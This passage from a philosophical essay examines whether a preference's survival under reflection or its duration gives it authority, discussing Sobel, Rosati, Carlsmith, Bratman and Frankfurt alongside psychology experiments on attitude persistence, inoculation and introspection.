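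Smith's requirement of coherence would count against a craving that conflicts with everything else in a person's life. It is less useful against desires that come from an upbringing that shaped the person's whole outlook, because those desires may fit together extremely well. Smith also expected that fully rational people would converge on the same desires, in which case nobody's upbringing could decide the outcome. That would be a strong answer to the entrenchment objection, but he would need to show that they would converge without leaving out everyone who didn't.

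David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that anyone could be fully informed in the way these accounts require. On the view Rosati criticizes, as Norlin (1995) describes it, a person's good is what they would want for themselves if they understood, both intellectually and imaginatively, the various ways their life might go. But it may be impossible to know what a life is like without living it.

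Sobel considers two ways an ideal adviser might gain that experience. In the serial version, the adviser lives one life after another and remembers them all. But a villager's contentment may depend on never having seen a city, and an adviser who arrives in the village with vivid memories of Paris cannot share it. Living the village life first would only move the problem to a later life. In the amnesia version, the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This avoids the serial version's problem, but the adviser then has to weigh many memories from conflicting points of view, and may weigh them differently on different days.

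Rosati adds that the order and vividness of information can affect how a person responds to it, much as the order of arguments can affect which reflective equilibrium someone reaches. An account that doesn't specify order and vividness may therefore fail to pick out a single set of desires under "full information". Brandt asked for ideal vividness, but Piper reports that he admitted nobody can keep every feature of several alternatives equally in mind at once. The clearest memory may then have more influence regardless of its importance.

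These objections are less damaging if a theory of the good doesn't have to rank every pair of lives. *Against utilitarianism* argues that Sobel is wrong to require an adviser who never errs, and a commenter there compares the problem to baldness, where borderline cases don't make the word useless. If some of a person's informed selves would prefer one life and others another, perhaps neither life is better for that person. This is a reasonable answer to disagreement among informed selves, but it doesn't address entrenched desires. The alcoholic's craving might survive no matter how vividly, or in what order, he was given the information. All his informed selves would then agree, but only because he had been so thoroughly conditioned.

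### Adding responsiveness to reasons

Since the entrenchment objection concerns why a desire survives, an obvious repair is to add a second condition. A desire would then be rational only if

(a) it would survive the relevant information, and

(b) it is responsive to the reasons bearing on it.

If the two teachers found out that their pupils learned nothing from them, she would look for other work and he would carry on as before. His desire satisfies (a) but fails (b).

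Noggle gives several examples of motives that would fail (b), though he uses them to explain when a desire belongs to the person who has it. A psychologist kidnaps Jack and conditions him to feel an urge to bark like a dog whenever he sees a necktie. Jill has a similar desire, but hers comes from her culture, where mourners wear neckties and people bark to greet them respectfully. She would presumably lose the desire if the custom changed, but Jack would still feel the urge whatever he learned about neckties.

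Noggle also gives more ordinary examples. A man who wants a chocolate milkshake stops wanting it once he learns that it contains used motor oil. But children in Little League baseball still flinch after they become convinced that raising the glove is safer, and martial arts students who know that they should step to the side of an attacker keep stepping backwards. Noggle's explanation is that conditioning and experience can create a "quasi-belief", a stored piece of information that produces desires as a belief does but does not change when the person's beliefs do. Often only repeated practice removes it.

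A desire does not fail condition (b) just because of its origin. Shope points out that a belief can begin as a prejudice and later gain the support of good evidence, and he thinks something similar can happen to a desire. A woman's parents may have conditioned her to be honest before she could understand why. If she now sees what lies do to other people, and would make an exception to protect someone's life, her honesty satisfies (b).

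Noggle's Hansel is a harder case. He is too easily distracted at work, so he deliberately conditions himself to want to work whenever he is on the job. Noggle thinks most people would call the new desire Hansel's own. But it might well continue for a while after the work had become pointless, and it would then fail (b). A defender could instead apply (b) to Hansel's decision to condition himself, since he would presumably undo the conditioning once he saw no more use for it. The defender would still have to explain why a desire can count as responsive because a decision about it is responsive.

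Condition (b) also depends heavily on how the words "bearing on it" are understood. The alcoholic's craving responds to some facts, since he would put the bottle down if he learned that it contained water. To show that the craving fails (b), one has to say that his liver and his family also bear on whether to drink. Brandt cannot say this if a fact bears on a desire only when it affects that desire. And perhaps nothing bears on a liking for carols except how they sound. Condition (b) therefore needs a further view about which considerations count as reasons for a given desire before it can give definite results, and Brandt wanted to do without that kind of view.

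### The novel and the bliss machine

Carlsmith's examples are even harder, because the people in them do respond to something. After the novel turns the altruist into an egoist, he may be able to explain what persuaded him and be willing to reconsider if someone finds a mistake in the book, so his egoism could satisfy both conditions. Whether his earlier altruism also satisfied them depends on the novel. If it offers insight, his altruism lasted only because he had not read it, which is inertia. If it is a kind of brainwashing, its ability to change him is no evidence against his altruism.

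In the other example, people who spend time in a bliss-inducing machine regularly come to regard that time as the highest good. The machine gives their brains a strong reward signal of the same kind as those produced by travel, good food or romantic love. Someone who cares more about other things than about pleasure learns that the machine would change his mind too. It might addict him, or it might show him how good these experiences really are. His new desire could easily satisfy (b), since he would climb out if the bliss stopped.

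The accounts in the table treat the machine differently. Brandt could exclude it because he doesn't allow rewards or artificial states of feeling into the therapy. Lewis would have more trouble excluding it, since his ideal conditions require the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with a thing, and a person may have to feel that much bliss to imagine it properly. Brandt has more trouble excluding the novel. His rules would allow it if it described people's lives in accurate detail, without using evaluative language or relying on anyone's prestige.

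A more general rule would apply the idea behind (b) to the process that changes a desire, and distrust any influence that works regardless of its content. A speaker who could persuade his audience of anything, true or false, gives them no reason to trust what he has persuaded them of. But Carlsmith notes that people become attached to their home town and family in much this way, since they would have loved a different town or family had they grown up there. A manipulative influence may also depend heavily on its content. Perhaps the novel works only because of what it tells readers about selfishness, and a similar book about thrift would leave them unmoved.

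Someone who wants to count the novel as insight or as manipulation therefore needs a standard for telling the two apart before the test begins. One of the three sources Carlsmith considers for this standard is facts about which influences improve people's values, facts that hold whatever anybody thinks of them. But if there are such facts, they largely determine the test's result, and a subjectivist has to explain where they come from.

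The standard might instead come from the person's present attitudes, so that an altruist who distrusts the novel may leave it out. This protects him, but it would equally protect someone who has decided never to hear an argument against his religion. It also gives preferences about how to reflect more authority than other preferences, and implies that they can't be mistaken. And many people have no settled view of how they ought to reflect.

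The standard might instead come from the attitudes the person would have after idealization. This is circular unless we have already specified which idealization to use. The fact that people would approve of a process after undergoing it doesn't make it trustworthy, since effective brainwashing can also produce that approval.

### What a subjectivist can say

A subjectivist could reply that the choice of process may make little difference. Perhaps nearly every reasonable way of informing a person leads to similar values, and the novel and the machine are rare exceptions. The altruist could then find out what he values without first settling what is wrong with the novel. But nobody has shown that reasonable processes nearly always agree, and even if they do, one influence could corrupt them all in the same way.

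Another answer is to accept that there are several outcomes and rely on what they share. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can treat doing so as a mistake for him, even if those selves disagree about much else. This keeps some of the theory's ability to correct people, but it can't help with the novel, where the possible outcomes disagree about what the altruist wants to know.

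Carlsmith concludes that people have to choose which processes to trust. He compares idealized selves to candidate advisers. A person can ask what each would recommend, and why, and then decide how far to follow the advice. He describes a friend who was distressed to think that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend may reject that self and whatever process led to it. The choice partly creates the friend's values, and there need not be a prior fact about them for him to discover.

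On this view, it still matters whether a desire would survive reflection. Suppose an altruist learns that vivid facts about poverty would strengthen his concern for strangers, and that only one strange novel would end it. He has learned something useful about himself, and he may decide to trust the facts and avoid the book. But he can't treat survival as settling the matter, because he had to decide which challenges should count.

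The answer gives up much of what made idealized preferences attractive as a standard of value. The altruist can refuse to read the novel that would make him an egoist, and the egoist he would have become can be just as sure that the novel helped him see clearly. Neither has to be mistaken by his own standards. Gretel, too, can choose to trust the psychologist who conditioned her to trust him. A subjectivist can condemn the conditioning by appealing to the subjectivist's own values or to those Gretel held before she met the psychologist. But anyone who thinks her trust would be a mistake for her, regardless of what she valued before or after, is appealing to a standard that does not depend on her attitudes.

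## Arguments that duration matters in its own right

Time looks like a simpler test of a preference than reflection, because anyone can measure how long a preference has lasted, while a test by reflection requires deciding which challenges count. A test by time also fits how people ordinarily treat one another. Friends take someone's wish to emigrate more seriously after three years than after three days.

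There are two ways to defend the friends. On the *evidential claim*, three years are a sign that the wish is settled and did not come from a mood or a hurried thought. On the *constitutive claim*, the three years themselves help to give the wish authority, so that a person who acts on it is doing what she really wants. Suppose a second woman has wanted to emigrate only since Tuesday, and her friends somehow know that both wishes are equally well informed and equally likely to survive argument and the passing of time. If duration is only evidence, it adds nothing here, and the two wishes deserve equal respect. On the constitutive claim, the older wish still has some authority that the newer one lacks.

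### Moods, haste and practice

People's answers on a given day depend partly on their mood. Suppose that half of those who say today that they would like to emigrate have a settled wish and would say so on 95 percent of days, while the other half would say so on only 20 percent of days. Among those who say yes a second time, the share with a settled wish is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83 percent, and among those who say yes a third time it is about 96 percent.

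This calculation assumes that a person's mood on one occasion is independent of their mood on the next. Someone who answers on Monday and again on Tuesday may be equally miserable on both days, and then the second answer adds little. A night is long enough for most anger to pass, but a depression can last for months. Haste is a different problem because time alone doesn't correct a hurried answer. Delay gives people a chance to think, but those who don't use it may repeat their first answer. No interval would expose the commuter who has bought the same painkiller for twenty years, since neither mood nor haste explains his loyalty.

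Older preferences might also deserve more trust because people often have no definite preference until they have practiced choosing. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes an expectant father shopping for a stroller. He can't tell whether a heavy or a light one is better, since a heavy one may be steadier and a light one easier to steer. A mother who has owned a heavy stroller is sure that she wants a light one, and that weight matters more to her than anything else. Hoeffler and Ariely use the term "consolidation" for the process by which preferences become definite through experience.

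In one of their experiments, 39 students chose a microwave oven from a set of three, did this twelve times with different sets, and then rated all six ovens that had appeared. A choice counted as a violation if the student later rated another oven in the set more highly. Violations fell from 60 percent of choices in the first half to 49 percent in the second, while the students became faster, and more confident about how much price, capacity and power mattered to them. The improvement was statistically significant but modest. Random choices would produce violations about two-thirds of the time, so the early choices were only slightly better than chance. The later choices also came closer in time to the ratings, which could explain some of the improvement.

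Confidence was a poor guide to consistency in an experiment by Hoeffler and Ariely. They had 84 students listen to annoying noises in return for points that determined most of their pay. Some students began with easy choices between identical noises that earned different points. Others began with hard choices, such as between a loud noise that earned more and a quieter one that earned less. Everyone then made 45 more choices and rated the noises. The students who started with easy choices felt surer of their preferences than the others but were no more consistent. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that the hard choices produced more stable preferences, although the groups did not differ significantly in the planned comparison of total violations.

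None of the experiments included a delay of days or weeks, so they tested the effect of practice, not of time. Later findings conflict on how long such preferences last. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites one report that they last for years and another that they fade within minutes. If practice matters more than time, a man who has vaguely thought of emigrating for twenty years may have a less definite preference than a woman who has spent a hard month comparing jobs, rents and schools.

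Experience can also change a preference without making it less trustworthy. Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish consolidation, in which people become more certain of a preference they already have, from acquiring a taste, in which the preference itself changes. Many people, for example, dislike their first beer, begin with light, sweet ones, and later come to prefer bitter ones. Something similar can happen with moral views. A man might give up a lifelong prejudice after a month of working beside the people he despised. His old view lasted forty years and his new one is a few weeks old, but the reason he changed his mind is better evidence of which view to trust than how long he has held each.

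### An enduring request to die

The Voluntary Assisted Dying Act 2017 of Victoria, Australia, uses duration as evidence in this way. Before a terminally ill person can receive help to die, two doctors must each be satisfied that the person understands the relevant information, including the options for treatment and palliative care, that the person is acting "voluntarily and without coercion", and that the request is "enduring". The person must ask three times, once in writing, and the Act as passed required at least nine days between the first request and the last.

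Each requirement guards against a different mistake. A man who doesn't know that doctors could treat his pain may freely and repeatedly ask to die, though he would not want to if he knew. A woman under pressure from a son impatient for his inheritance may know all the facts and ask every week for a year. Another man asks to die on the night he hears his diagnosis. He understands what the doctor told him and nobody is pressing him, but he may feel differently once the shock has passed, and only the requirement that a request endure gives him time to find out.

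Shock may pass within nine days, but a long depression will not, and the Act separately requires doctors to assess whether the person can make the decision. A request can also last because the patient has no better option. If the only hospice nearby is full, a patient might repeat her request for months and then stop on the day a bed becomes free. Her doctors can meet their duty to tell her about palliative care even if they cannot provide any.

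The Act makes more sense on the evidential claim than on the constitutive one. Someone who is likely to die within the nine days does not have to wait, although the doctors must still find the request enduring. This is reasonable if the wait is a way of gathering evidence, since the person may die before it ends. The person may also withdraw at any time, so a refusal made a minute ago overrides a year of requests. If a wish gained authority simply by lasting, the year of requests ought to count for something against the refusal. A defender of the constitutive claim could reply that the law favours life because death is irreversible. That may well be right, but it explains the rule by what is at stake and doesn't support the idea that older wishes have more authority.

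### Plans and policies

The philosopher Michael Bratman makes the most developed case for the constitutive claim. He starts with the problem of which of a person's desires count as what they really want. Suppose a man wants revenge and also wants not to act on that desire. Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that the man's real wishes are his second-order desires, which are about which of his desires he should act on. Gary Watson replied that a second-order desire is just another desire, and that Frankfurt had not explained why it should have special standing.

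Bratman's *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) emphasizes that people make plans and policies, and that they think of themselves as persisting through time. The reviewer of his essay collection *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains how Bratman uses this to answer Watson. Suppose the man has a policy of giving no weight to revenge in his decisions. The policy coordinates what he does this year with what he does next year, which requires it to refer to his earlier and later decisions as his own. According to a theory of personal identity going back to John Locke, such links between earlier and later states of mind make someone the same person over time. So the policy is part of what makes him who he is, and when it controls his desire for revenge, he is the one controlling it.

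One can doubt both the theory of identity and whether it singles out the right states of mind. Christopher Evan Franklin argues that an unwilling addict's craving for cocaine also creates links between earlier and later states of mind, even though the addict is alienated from the craving. Hinchman (2017) similarly holds in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* that an unwilling addict can make plans and have stable intentions that do not speak for him.

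The argument also does not show that a policy gains authority as the years go by. On this view, a policy has authority because it organizes a life over time, and it can start doing that on the day the person adopts it. At most, the argument shows that a policy someone *intends* to keep has more authority than a passing wish.

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) gives a person's actual history more weight. He discusses Sartre's example of a young man who must either stay with his mother or join the Free French, who were fighting the German occupation. The man values both and cannot rank them, so more thought will not settle what he should do. Suppose he decides to stay, then reconsiders and leaves, without having learned anything new. Each decision expresses something he cares about, so he governs himself on both occasions. But Bratman thinks he governs himself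 less fully over the whole period than if he had kept to his first decision.

His reason is that carrying out a plan resembles acting with other people. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it together, and each fits their own plans to the other's. Similarly, a person who follows through on a plan fits today's actions to yesterday's intentions, and made the plan yesterday expecting to do so. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can influence what they did last year. Bratman points out that when several generations build a cathedral, the later builders cannot influence the earlier ones either.

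This gives the constitutive claim real but limited support. Two young men might have the same values and information, but only one has already decided to stay with his mother. If he cares about governing his life over time, he has a reason to stay that the other man lacks, and he would not find it by thinking harder about his mother or the war. The reason comes from his history, and it applies when reflection leaves more than one answer open.

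It is less clear that the reason gets stronger with time, since a decision made yesterday provides it too. Bratman considers Thomas Kelly's suggestion that it can be sensible to keep going so that one's earlier efforts will not have been in vain. On that view, three years of nursing his mother would give the man more reason to stay than three days would. Bratman doesn't rely on this, because people can have reason to keep a resolution they have not yet put any effort into.

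### Would inertia be enough?

In Bratman's account, people keep to their plans because they want to govern their own lives over time, though they may want other things more. He dismisses a bare liking for consistency as a concern for tidiness. He also does not think that people should keep to a plan just because they have it, since continuing has to fit what they care about now. If a law student comes to believe that she has conclusive reason to switch from criminal law to tort law, carrying on would be "stubbornness".

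Bratman's last safeguard concerns regret. Suppose someone resolves in the morning to drink only one glass of wine at a party, but at the party thinks it would be better to drink more. If she keeps to one glass, she will not regret it the next day. In Gregory Kavka's puzzle, a person receives a large reward just for deciding to drink a disgusting toxin later. Once she has the reward, she gains nothing by drinking the toxin and will regret it if she does. So Bratman can say that keeping the resolution about wine is self-government and that drinking the toxin is not.

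These conditions deal well with people who ignore reasons they recognize, but they don't exclude inertia. As far as the commuter knows, his policy of buying one brand of painkiller fits everything he cares about. He may be annoyed when he learns about the cheaper packet. But Bratman's test is how he would later view the decision given the factual beliefs he had when he made it, and given those beliefs it was sensible. This is acceptable for a theory of self-government, since people can govern their own lives even when they have bad information. But it means a policy can be fully a person's own without being what they would want if they knew more.

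Franklin raises the opposite worry, that a sudden change of mind can also be a person's own. Kevin is torn between spending the summer on philosophy and devoting it to his family. In a moment of awakening, he judges that he should devote it to his family and decides to do so. Franklin counts the decision as self-determined, and argues that Bratman cannot, because Kevin had not identified with that desire before he decided. Bratman partly answers this in a later paper, where he allows that Kevin may govern himself at the moment he decides, even if his summer plans do not fit together over time. If Kevin has conclusive reason to change, keeping to the old plan would be stubborn. In that case, the break with his past is not a defect in the decision, and he has no reason to distrust the decision because it is new.

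### Frankfurt on commitment and satisfaction

Frankfurt also had to answer Watson, and *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (Rostbøll, 2004) traces his attempts. In the 1980s, Frankfurt compared forming a commitment to checking a sum. A person could keep checking forever, but at some point he adopts the answer without reservation, believing that further accurate inquiry would not change his mind. Frankfurt called such a commitment *decisive* and thought people could make a desire fully their own by committing to it this way.

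A decisive commitment therefore includes a prediction that one's judgment is robust. Making the commitment takes no particular length of time, and the prediction may be false. Inertia is not enough for a commitment, because someone who has never considered a question has committed himself to nothing. Entrenched views can qualify, since stubborn people are often certain that no inquiry could change their minds. The lecture notes on Frankfurt from MIT OpenCourseWare offer a weaker reading, on which the person only has to decide that further checking is unwarranted, not believe that it would find no conflict. A stubborn person would meet that condition even more easily.

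Frankfurt later noticed that people can make decisions they are not satisfied with, and he replaced decision with satisfaction in his account. He wrote that being satisfied is a matter of "simply having no interest in making changes". Taken alone, this is close to a description of inertia. A woman who grew up where girls left school at twelve might have no interest in studying at fifteen, thirty or fifty, yet she might enroll at once if an evening school opened in her village. Rostbøll objects that Frankfurt's satisfied person looks very much like what Frankfurt called a *wanton*, a creature that does not care which of its desires it acts on. He thinks we also need to know how a person came to be satisfied.

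Frankfurt guarded against this in *The Faintest Passion*, the essay Rostbøll criticizes, by requiring that a person's lack of interest in change come from their understanding and evaluation of their own condition. If the woman has never thought about her schooling, she does not meet this requirement. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* defends Frankfurt along similar lines, arguing that critics have often missed how much he wanted to avoid passivity in what people care about.

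But suppose she has thought about it and concluded that school is not for people like her. She then seems to qualify, although her preference has lasted only because she never had an alternative. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, allows that people may accept their desires "in weary resignation", and says acceptance is so effortless that they generally do not notice it. He also holds that what counts is how people now define and manage themselves, whatever made them as they are, and rejects the idea that a person's history matters in the way Rostbøll suggests.

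Frankfurt's view therefore gives little support to the constitutive claim, because if the history of a desire does not matter, neither does how long the person has had it. People tend to keep desires they are satisfied with, so persistence is some evidence of satisfaction, but on his view a desire could be fully someone's own on the day they first have it.

### Choices that change the chooser

Duration is least helpful when a choice will determine which preference lasts. The philosopher Krister Bykvist raised this problem in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), with the example of a person deciding whether to marry. She will prefer to be single if she marries, and married if she stays single. Suppose either preference would last forty years. She cannot decide by asking which one would last, because each would last only if she made the choice that goes against it.

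The reverse problem is probably more common. A couple might be glad for the rest of their lives if they had a child, and just as glad if they did not. Twenty years later, they would have a settled preference for whatever they had done. That preference would be real, and perhaps a sign that the decision had turned out well, but it could not show that the other choice would have been worse.

Bratman's condition about regret does not settle either case. If the woman plans to marry, she will regret both keeping to her plan and abandoning it. The couple will regret neither choice. One might instead give priority to the existing preference, especially if it is an old one. But even if the woman has wanted to marry for ten years, she has wanted it only while single, and she knows that the wish will not survive the wedding.

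Bykvist's own answer is to compare how she would feel about each life while leading it, and to ignore how she would feel about the life she was not leading. If she would be mildly discontented married and miserable single, marrying is better for her, even though she would spend the next forty years wishing she were single.

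## Experiments in which lasting and surviving challenge come apart

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), the psychologist William McGuire expected many beliefs that people have held since childhood to be easy to overturn. People tend to avoid arguments against what they believe, and if everyone around them shares a belief, they may never hear it challenged. He compared such people to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who is healthy until the first infection. If he was right, that is evidence against the assumption that a wish that has lasted for years is usually a settled one.

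### Beliefs that nobody had attacked

He tested the idea on 168 psychology students at the University of Illinois, using four health beliefs that hardly any student disputed: everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, everyone should see a doctor once a year, people should brush their teeth after every meal, and penicillin has been of great benefit to mankind. The students thought they were taking a test of analytic ability. They read passages of about 600 words, with five minutes to underline the main points of each, and rated their own beliefs on a 15-point scale at the end of the two-hour session.

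Students rated a belief 12.44 on average when they had read nothing about it, and 9.94 when they had read one passage attacking it. One argument against yearly checkups was that they would swamp medical facilities, and another was that people with symptoms would put off seeing a doctor until the next appointment.

Many of the students also read a defense of the belief. A supportive passage gave two arguments for it, while a rebuttal raised two objections and answered them. The table shows the average ratings when students read the defense before the attack.

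| Defense | After an attack using the objections already answered | After an attack using new objections |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | – | 10.54 |
| Rebuttals | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

When no attack followed, the supporting arguments worked best. They raised the average to 13.48, and no other defense produced a significant increase. But when an attack followed, the students who had read them ended up only slightly above those who had no defense, so anyone who had surveyed the students before the attack would have recommended the wrong passage.

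Rebuttals protected the beliefs almost completely against the objections they answered, but hardly at all against new ones. When students read the rebuttals after an attack that used new objections, the average was 9.62, slightly worse than with no defense. So whether these beliefs seemed robust depended on which two objections the experimenter happened to choose. Students who read both kinds of defense kept their beliefs fairly well under either attack. McGuire thought the rebuttals alarmed them enough to make them take the supporting arguments seriously.

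Students who read an attack on the belief and then an answer to it rated the belief at 12.31 on average, about the same as students who read the answer first. The drop to 9.94 may therefore show only that people were badly prepared to defend the belief, as in Tormala and Rucker's toothbrushing example.

The experiment cannot show whether the students' beliefs would survive good reflection, because the passages on both sides were propaganda. At the end of the session, the experimenters told the students that they had written the passages without any necessary regard for evidence or expert opinion. Doctors no longer advise healthy people to have a chest X-ray every year, so students who stopped believing in yearly X-rays may have ended with a better opinion for bad reasons.

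The results fit the idea of inertia well. The students seemed sure of these beliefs, probably because they had never had a reason to examine them, and a few minutes' reading weakened the beliefs. But McGuire did not measure how long anyone had held them. He inferred that they had gone unchallenged from how widely students shared them. He also did not question the students again later, so the effect of an attack might have worn off by the following week.

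Time might even make a belief more resistant. In two earlier experiments, where the attack came two days or a week after the rebuttals, the rebuttals did protect against new objections. McGuire thought that a rebuttal makes people realize they may have to defend a belief, but that they need time to find arguments because they have had no practice. He expected the protection to grow for a while and then decline as they lost interest. If he was right, a student could give the same rating on Monday and Friday but be much harder to persuade on Friday. However, this evidence comes from comparing separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

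He also warned against applying the results to controversial beliefs. Someone who opposes the death penalty knows that others disagree and has probably already collected some arguments. They might make better use of supporting arguments than the students did, and might prefer not to read rebuttals because these would remind them how much the other side has to say.

### Equal persistence, unequal resistance

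Research on advertising compares persistence and resistance more directly. Haugtvedt, Schumann and colleagues (1994), in *Advertising Repetition and Variation Strategies*, studied the effects of varying an advertisement instead of repeating it unchanged. In their first study, different ways of varying it led people to like the product equally, but for quite different reasons. In the second, the attitudes also appeared equally persistent, and people were equally confident in them. But when a message attacked the product, some attitudes resisted the attack better than others, depending on which kind of advertising had produced them.

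*Predicting the Effectiveness of Different Strategies of Advertising Variation* (Schumann, Petty and Clemons, 1990) distinguishes cosmetic from substantive variation, which suggests how an attitude could last without being able to survive a challenge. Suppose a company runs six advertisements for a pen. If the variation is cosmetic, only the picture or layout changes, whereas if it is substantive, each advertisement gives a different reason to buy the pen. A customer who saw the cosmetic set might come away with a pleasant feeling about the pen, and one who saw the substantive set with six reasons for buying it. Both might like the pen equally a few weeks later, and their attitudes would differ only after a rival company pointed out that it leaks.

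The experiment is important because it measured persistence and resistance in the same attitudes. Confidence did not distinguish the attitudes either, so asking people how sure they are is no substitute for testing resistance. But finding no difference in persistence is weaker evidence than finding a difference in resistance, because a small difference is easy to miss and one may appear only over a longer interval.

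Persistence and resistance probably go together more often than not. In a chapter of *Resistance and Persuasion* (Knowles and Linn, eds., 2004), Duane Wegener and colleagues treat them as separate marks of a strong attitude, but report that both tend to increase with how much thought went into forming it. Lindenberger (2025), in *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?*, points out that researchers measure that thought in different ways, so the size of the tendency may depend partly on the measure. If the tendency holds generally, an attitude that has lasted is somewhat more likely than a new one to survive an attack. The advertising experiment is an exception, and it shows how wrong someone could be if they relied on the tendency in a particular case.

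Another chapter in Knowles and Linn's collection, by Haugtvedt and three colleagues, describes a later experiment on shampoo. Students first read an editorial on what young consumers want, which emphasized either practical qualities or pleasure. They then saw an advertisement listing the shampoo's practical benefits, such as protection from the sun. Both groups liked the shampoo equally. They then read that more than half the people who had tried it were dissatisfied, and that none wanted to switch to it. The students who had read about practical qualities changed their minds less. The chapter's explanation is that the editorial had led them to think harder about the advertisement.

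This experiment had no delay, and the chapter calls the results tentative. It is also far from clear that the more resistant group did better. If most people who try a shampoo dislike it, that is a fairly good reason to think less of it. An advertiser would be pleased with customers who ignored this news, but those who changed their minds may have been more responsive to reasons.

### Resistance without good judgment

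People who think hard about a question can still be swayed by the order in which they hear the arguments. Wegener and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Haugtvedt and Wegener gave students one message for new nuclear power plants and one against. They had tested the messages beforehand to make sure they were equally strong, and they varied which one came first. The first message had more influence on students who believed the plants might be built in their own or a neighboring state, which gave them a reason to pay attention. The second had more influence on students who believed the plants were for distant states.

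The students with more at stake thought of more objections to the second message, so in one sense they defended their opinions well, but those opinions depended on which message they had read first. A student who found many faults in the case against nuclear power might well have found as many in the case for it if the messages had come in the other order. Thinking made these students more resistant to challenge but did not remove the influence of their arbitrary starting point, much as in the toy model of reflection.

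People who think hard also pay more attention to how good an argument is, so it would be too strong to call this entrenchment. In another experiment on nuclear power in the same chapter, Fabrigar and colleagues gave students strong, mixed or weak arguments against their views. The quality of the arguments had more effect on students who had a personal stake and nothing to distract them. But these students' earlier opinions also had more influence on what they thought while reading, and they interpreted the arguments more in their own favor.

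People can also keep an opinion with hardly any thought. In another experiment by Haugtvedt and Wegener, students read a strong case for requiring a comprehensive exam for graduation, which they believed came from a Princeton education professor. They then read a weak case against it. When this second message also came from a credible source, the students whom the exam would affect resisted it better than the others. When it came from a janitor at Michigan State University, neither group changed its opinion much. Students who had never thought hard about the exam could keep their opinion by dismissing the janitor.

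An experimenter who recorded only whether people changed their minds would have counted both groups as resistant. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* makes a related distinction between motivated resistance, in which people do not want to be influenced, and outcome resistance, which is only the absence of change. Entrenchment is even harder to identify, because someone may reject a bad argument simply because it is bad. An experimenter looking for entrenchment has to include challenges that ought to change the person's mind.

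In similar work that they describe in Knowles and Linn's collection, Brad Sagarin and Robert Cialdini tried to teach people to distrust fake experts in advertisements without making them distrust everyone. In their third experiment, 320 students at Arizona State University read one of four packets before rating two advertisements, one with a genuine expert and one with an impostor. In the most effective packet, students first rated an advertisement in which a man who looked like a stockbroker recommended a financial newspaper's website. They then read that he had no name or credentials, and that anyone who had found him even somewhat convincing had "got fooled".

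These students found the impostor less persuasive, and the genuine expert more persuasive, than did students who had received no such lesson. A packet that told students they were vulnerable, without first demonstrating it, did not significantly increase their resistance to the impostor. The students who had taken the lesson also rated advertisements higher when they listed strong features of the product rather than weak ones, so they were not judging by the expert alone.

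This is good evidence that resistance can be selective, which is what we should expect to see if people respond to reasons. Averaging the results for the two advertisements would have hidden this selectivity, since the students had become harder to persuade with one and easier to persuade with the other. But the test depended on Sagarin and Cialdini deciding in advance which expert deserved to be believed. That was easy with an actor in a suit, but would be much harder with an argument about abortion or the fair distribution of wealth.

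### A preference that changed and then seemed to return

In these experiments, attitudes that had lasted, or seemed likely to last, gave way when someone attacked them. The psychologist Timothy Wilson studied something close to the reverse, in which thinking about a preference changes it only temporarily. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than the other students did. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses, and analyzing their reasons also moved their choices away from expert opinion.

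One objection to judging people's tastes this way is that a student who likes a jam the experts dislike has not made a mistake. The next experiment therefore let the students judge for themselves. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two were reproductions of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh. The other three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break".

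About half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about unrelated matters, such as why they had chosen their university. All the students then rated the posters, and the experimenter told them they could take one home. They chose alone from rolled-up copies, so they had no need to impress anyone.

Among the students who had not analyzed their reasons, 20 of 21 (95 percent) chose an art poster, compared with 14 of 22 (64 percent) among those who had. An experimenter telephoned the students, after an average of 25 days for most of them, to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up, and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. The students who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied overall.

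They had not been less satisfied at the start. Just before choosing, they liked the poster they were about to pick as much as the other students liked theirs. Something seems to have changed in the following weeks. Wilson and colleagues explain it as follows:

1. A student has an immediate reaction to a painting but cannot say exactly what causes it.
2. Asked for reasons, she writes down whatever is easy to put into words. A funny caption is easier to describe than the appeal of a Monet.
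3. She adopts the attitude that her reasons imply, and chooses accordingly.
4. At home she no longer analyzes the poster each time she sees it. Her usual way of judging pictures returns, and she regrets her choice.

The middle steps are well supported. The students who gave reasons wrote about twice as many for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although students who had not given reasons hardly ever chose one. The average correlation between their written reasons and their ratings was 0.93. The effects were generally larger among students who had taken few art classes, who presumably found it harder to explain what they saw in a painting.

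The evidence for the last step, the return of the students' old way of judging, is weaker. Nobody had recorded what the students thought of the posters before they wrote their reasons, and the researchers did not ask them to rate all five again when they telephoned. Wilson and colleagues inferred that the old way of judging had returned because that would explain the regret. But if it had, students who gave reasons and still chose an art poster should have been as happy with it as those who chose one without giving reasons, and they were less satisfied. The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, and the students' own choices determined which group they were in, but the difference suggests that there may be another explanation. Perhaps giving reasons led some of them to choose the wrong art poster.

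The whole experiment was small, too. If one more student in the comparison group had taken home a humorous poster, the difference in choices would not have been statistically significant by the test that Wilson and colleagues used. The differences in ratings and later satisfaction were also significant, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, but 40 telephone calls are little evidence for a general conclusion about reflection.

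### Was listing reasons a fair test of reflection?

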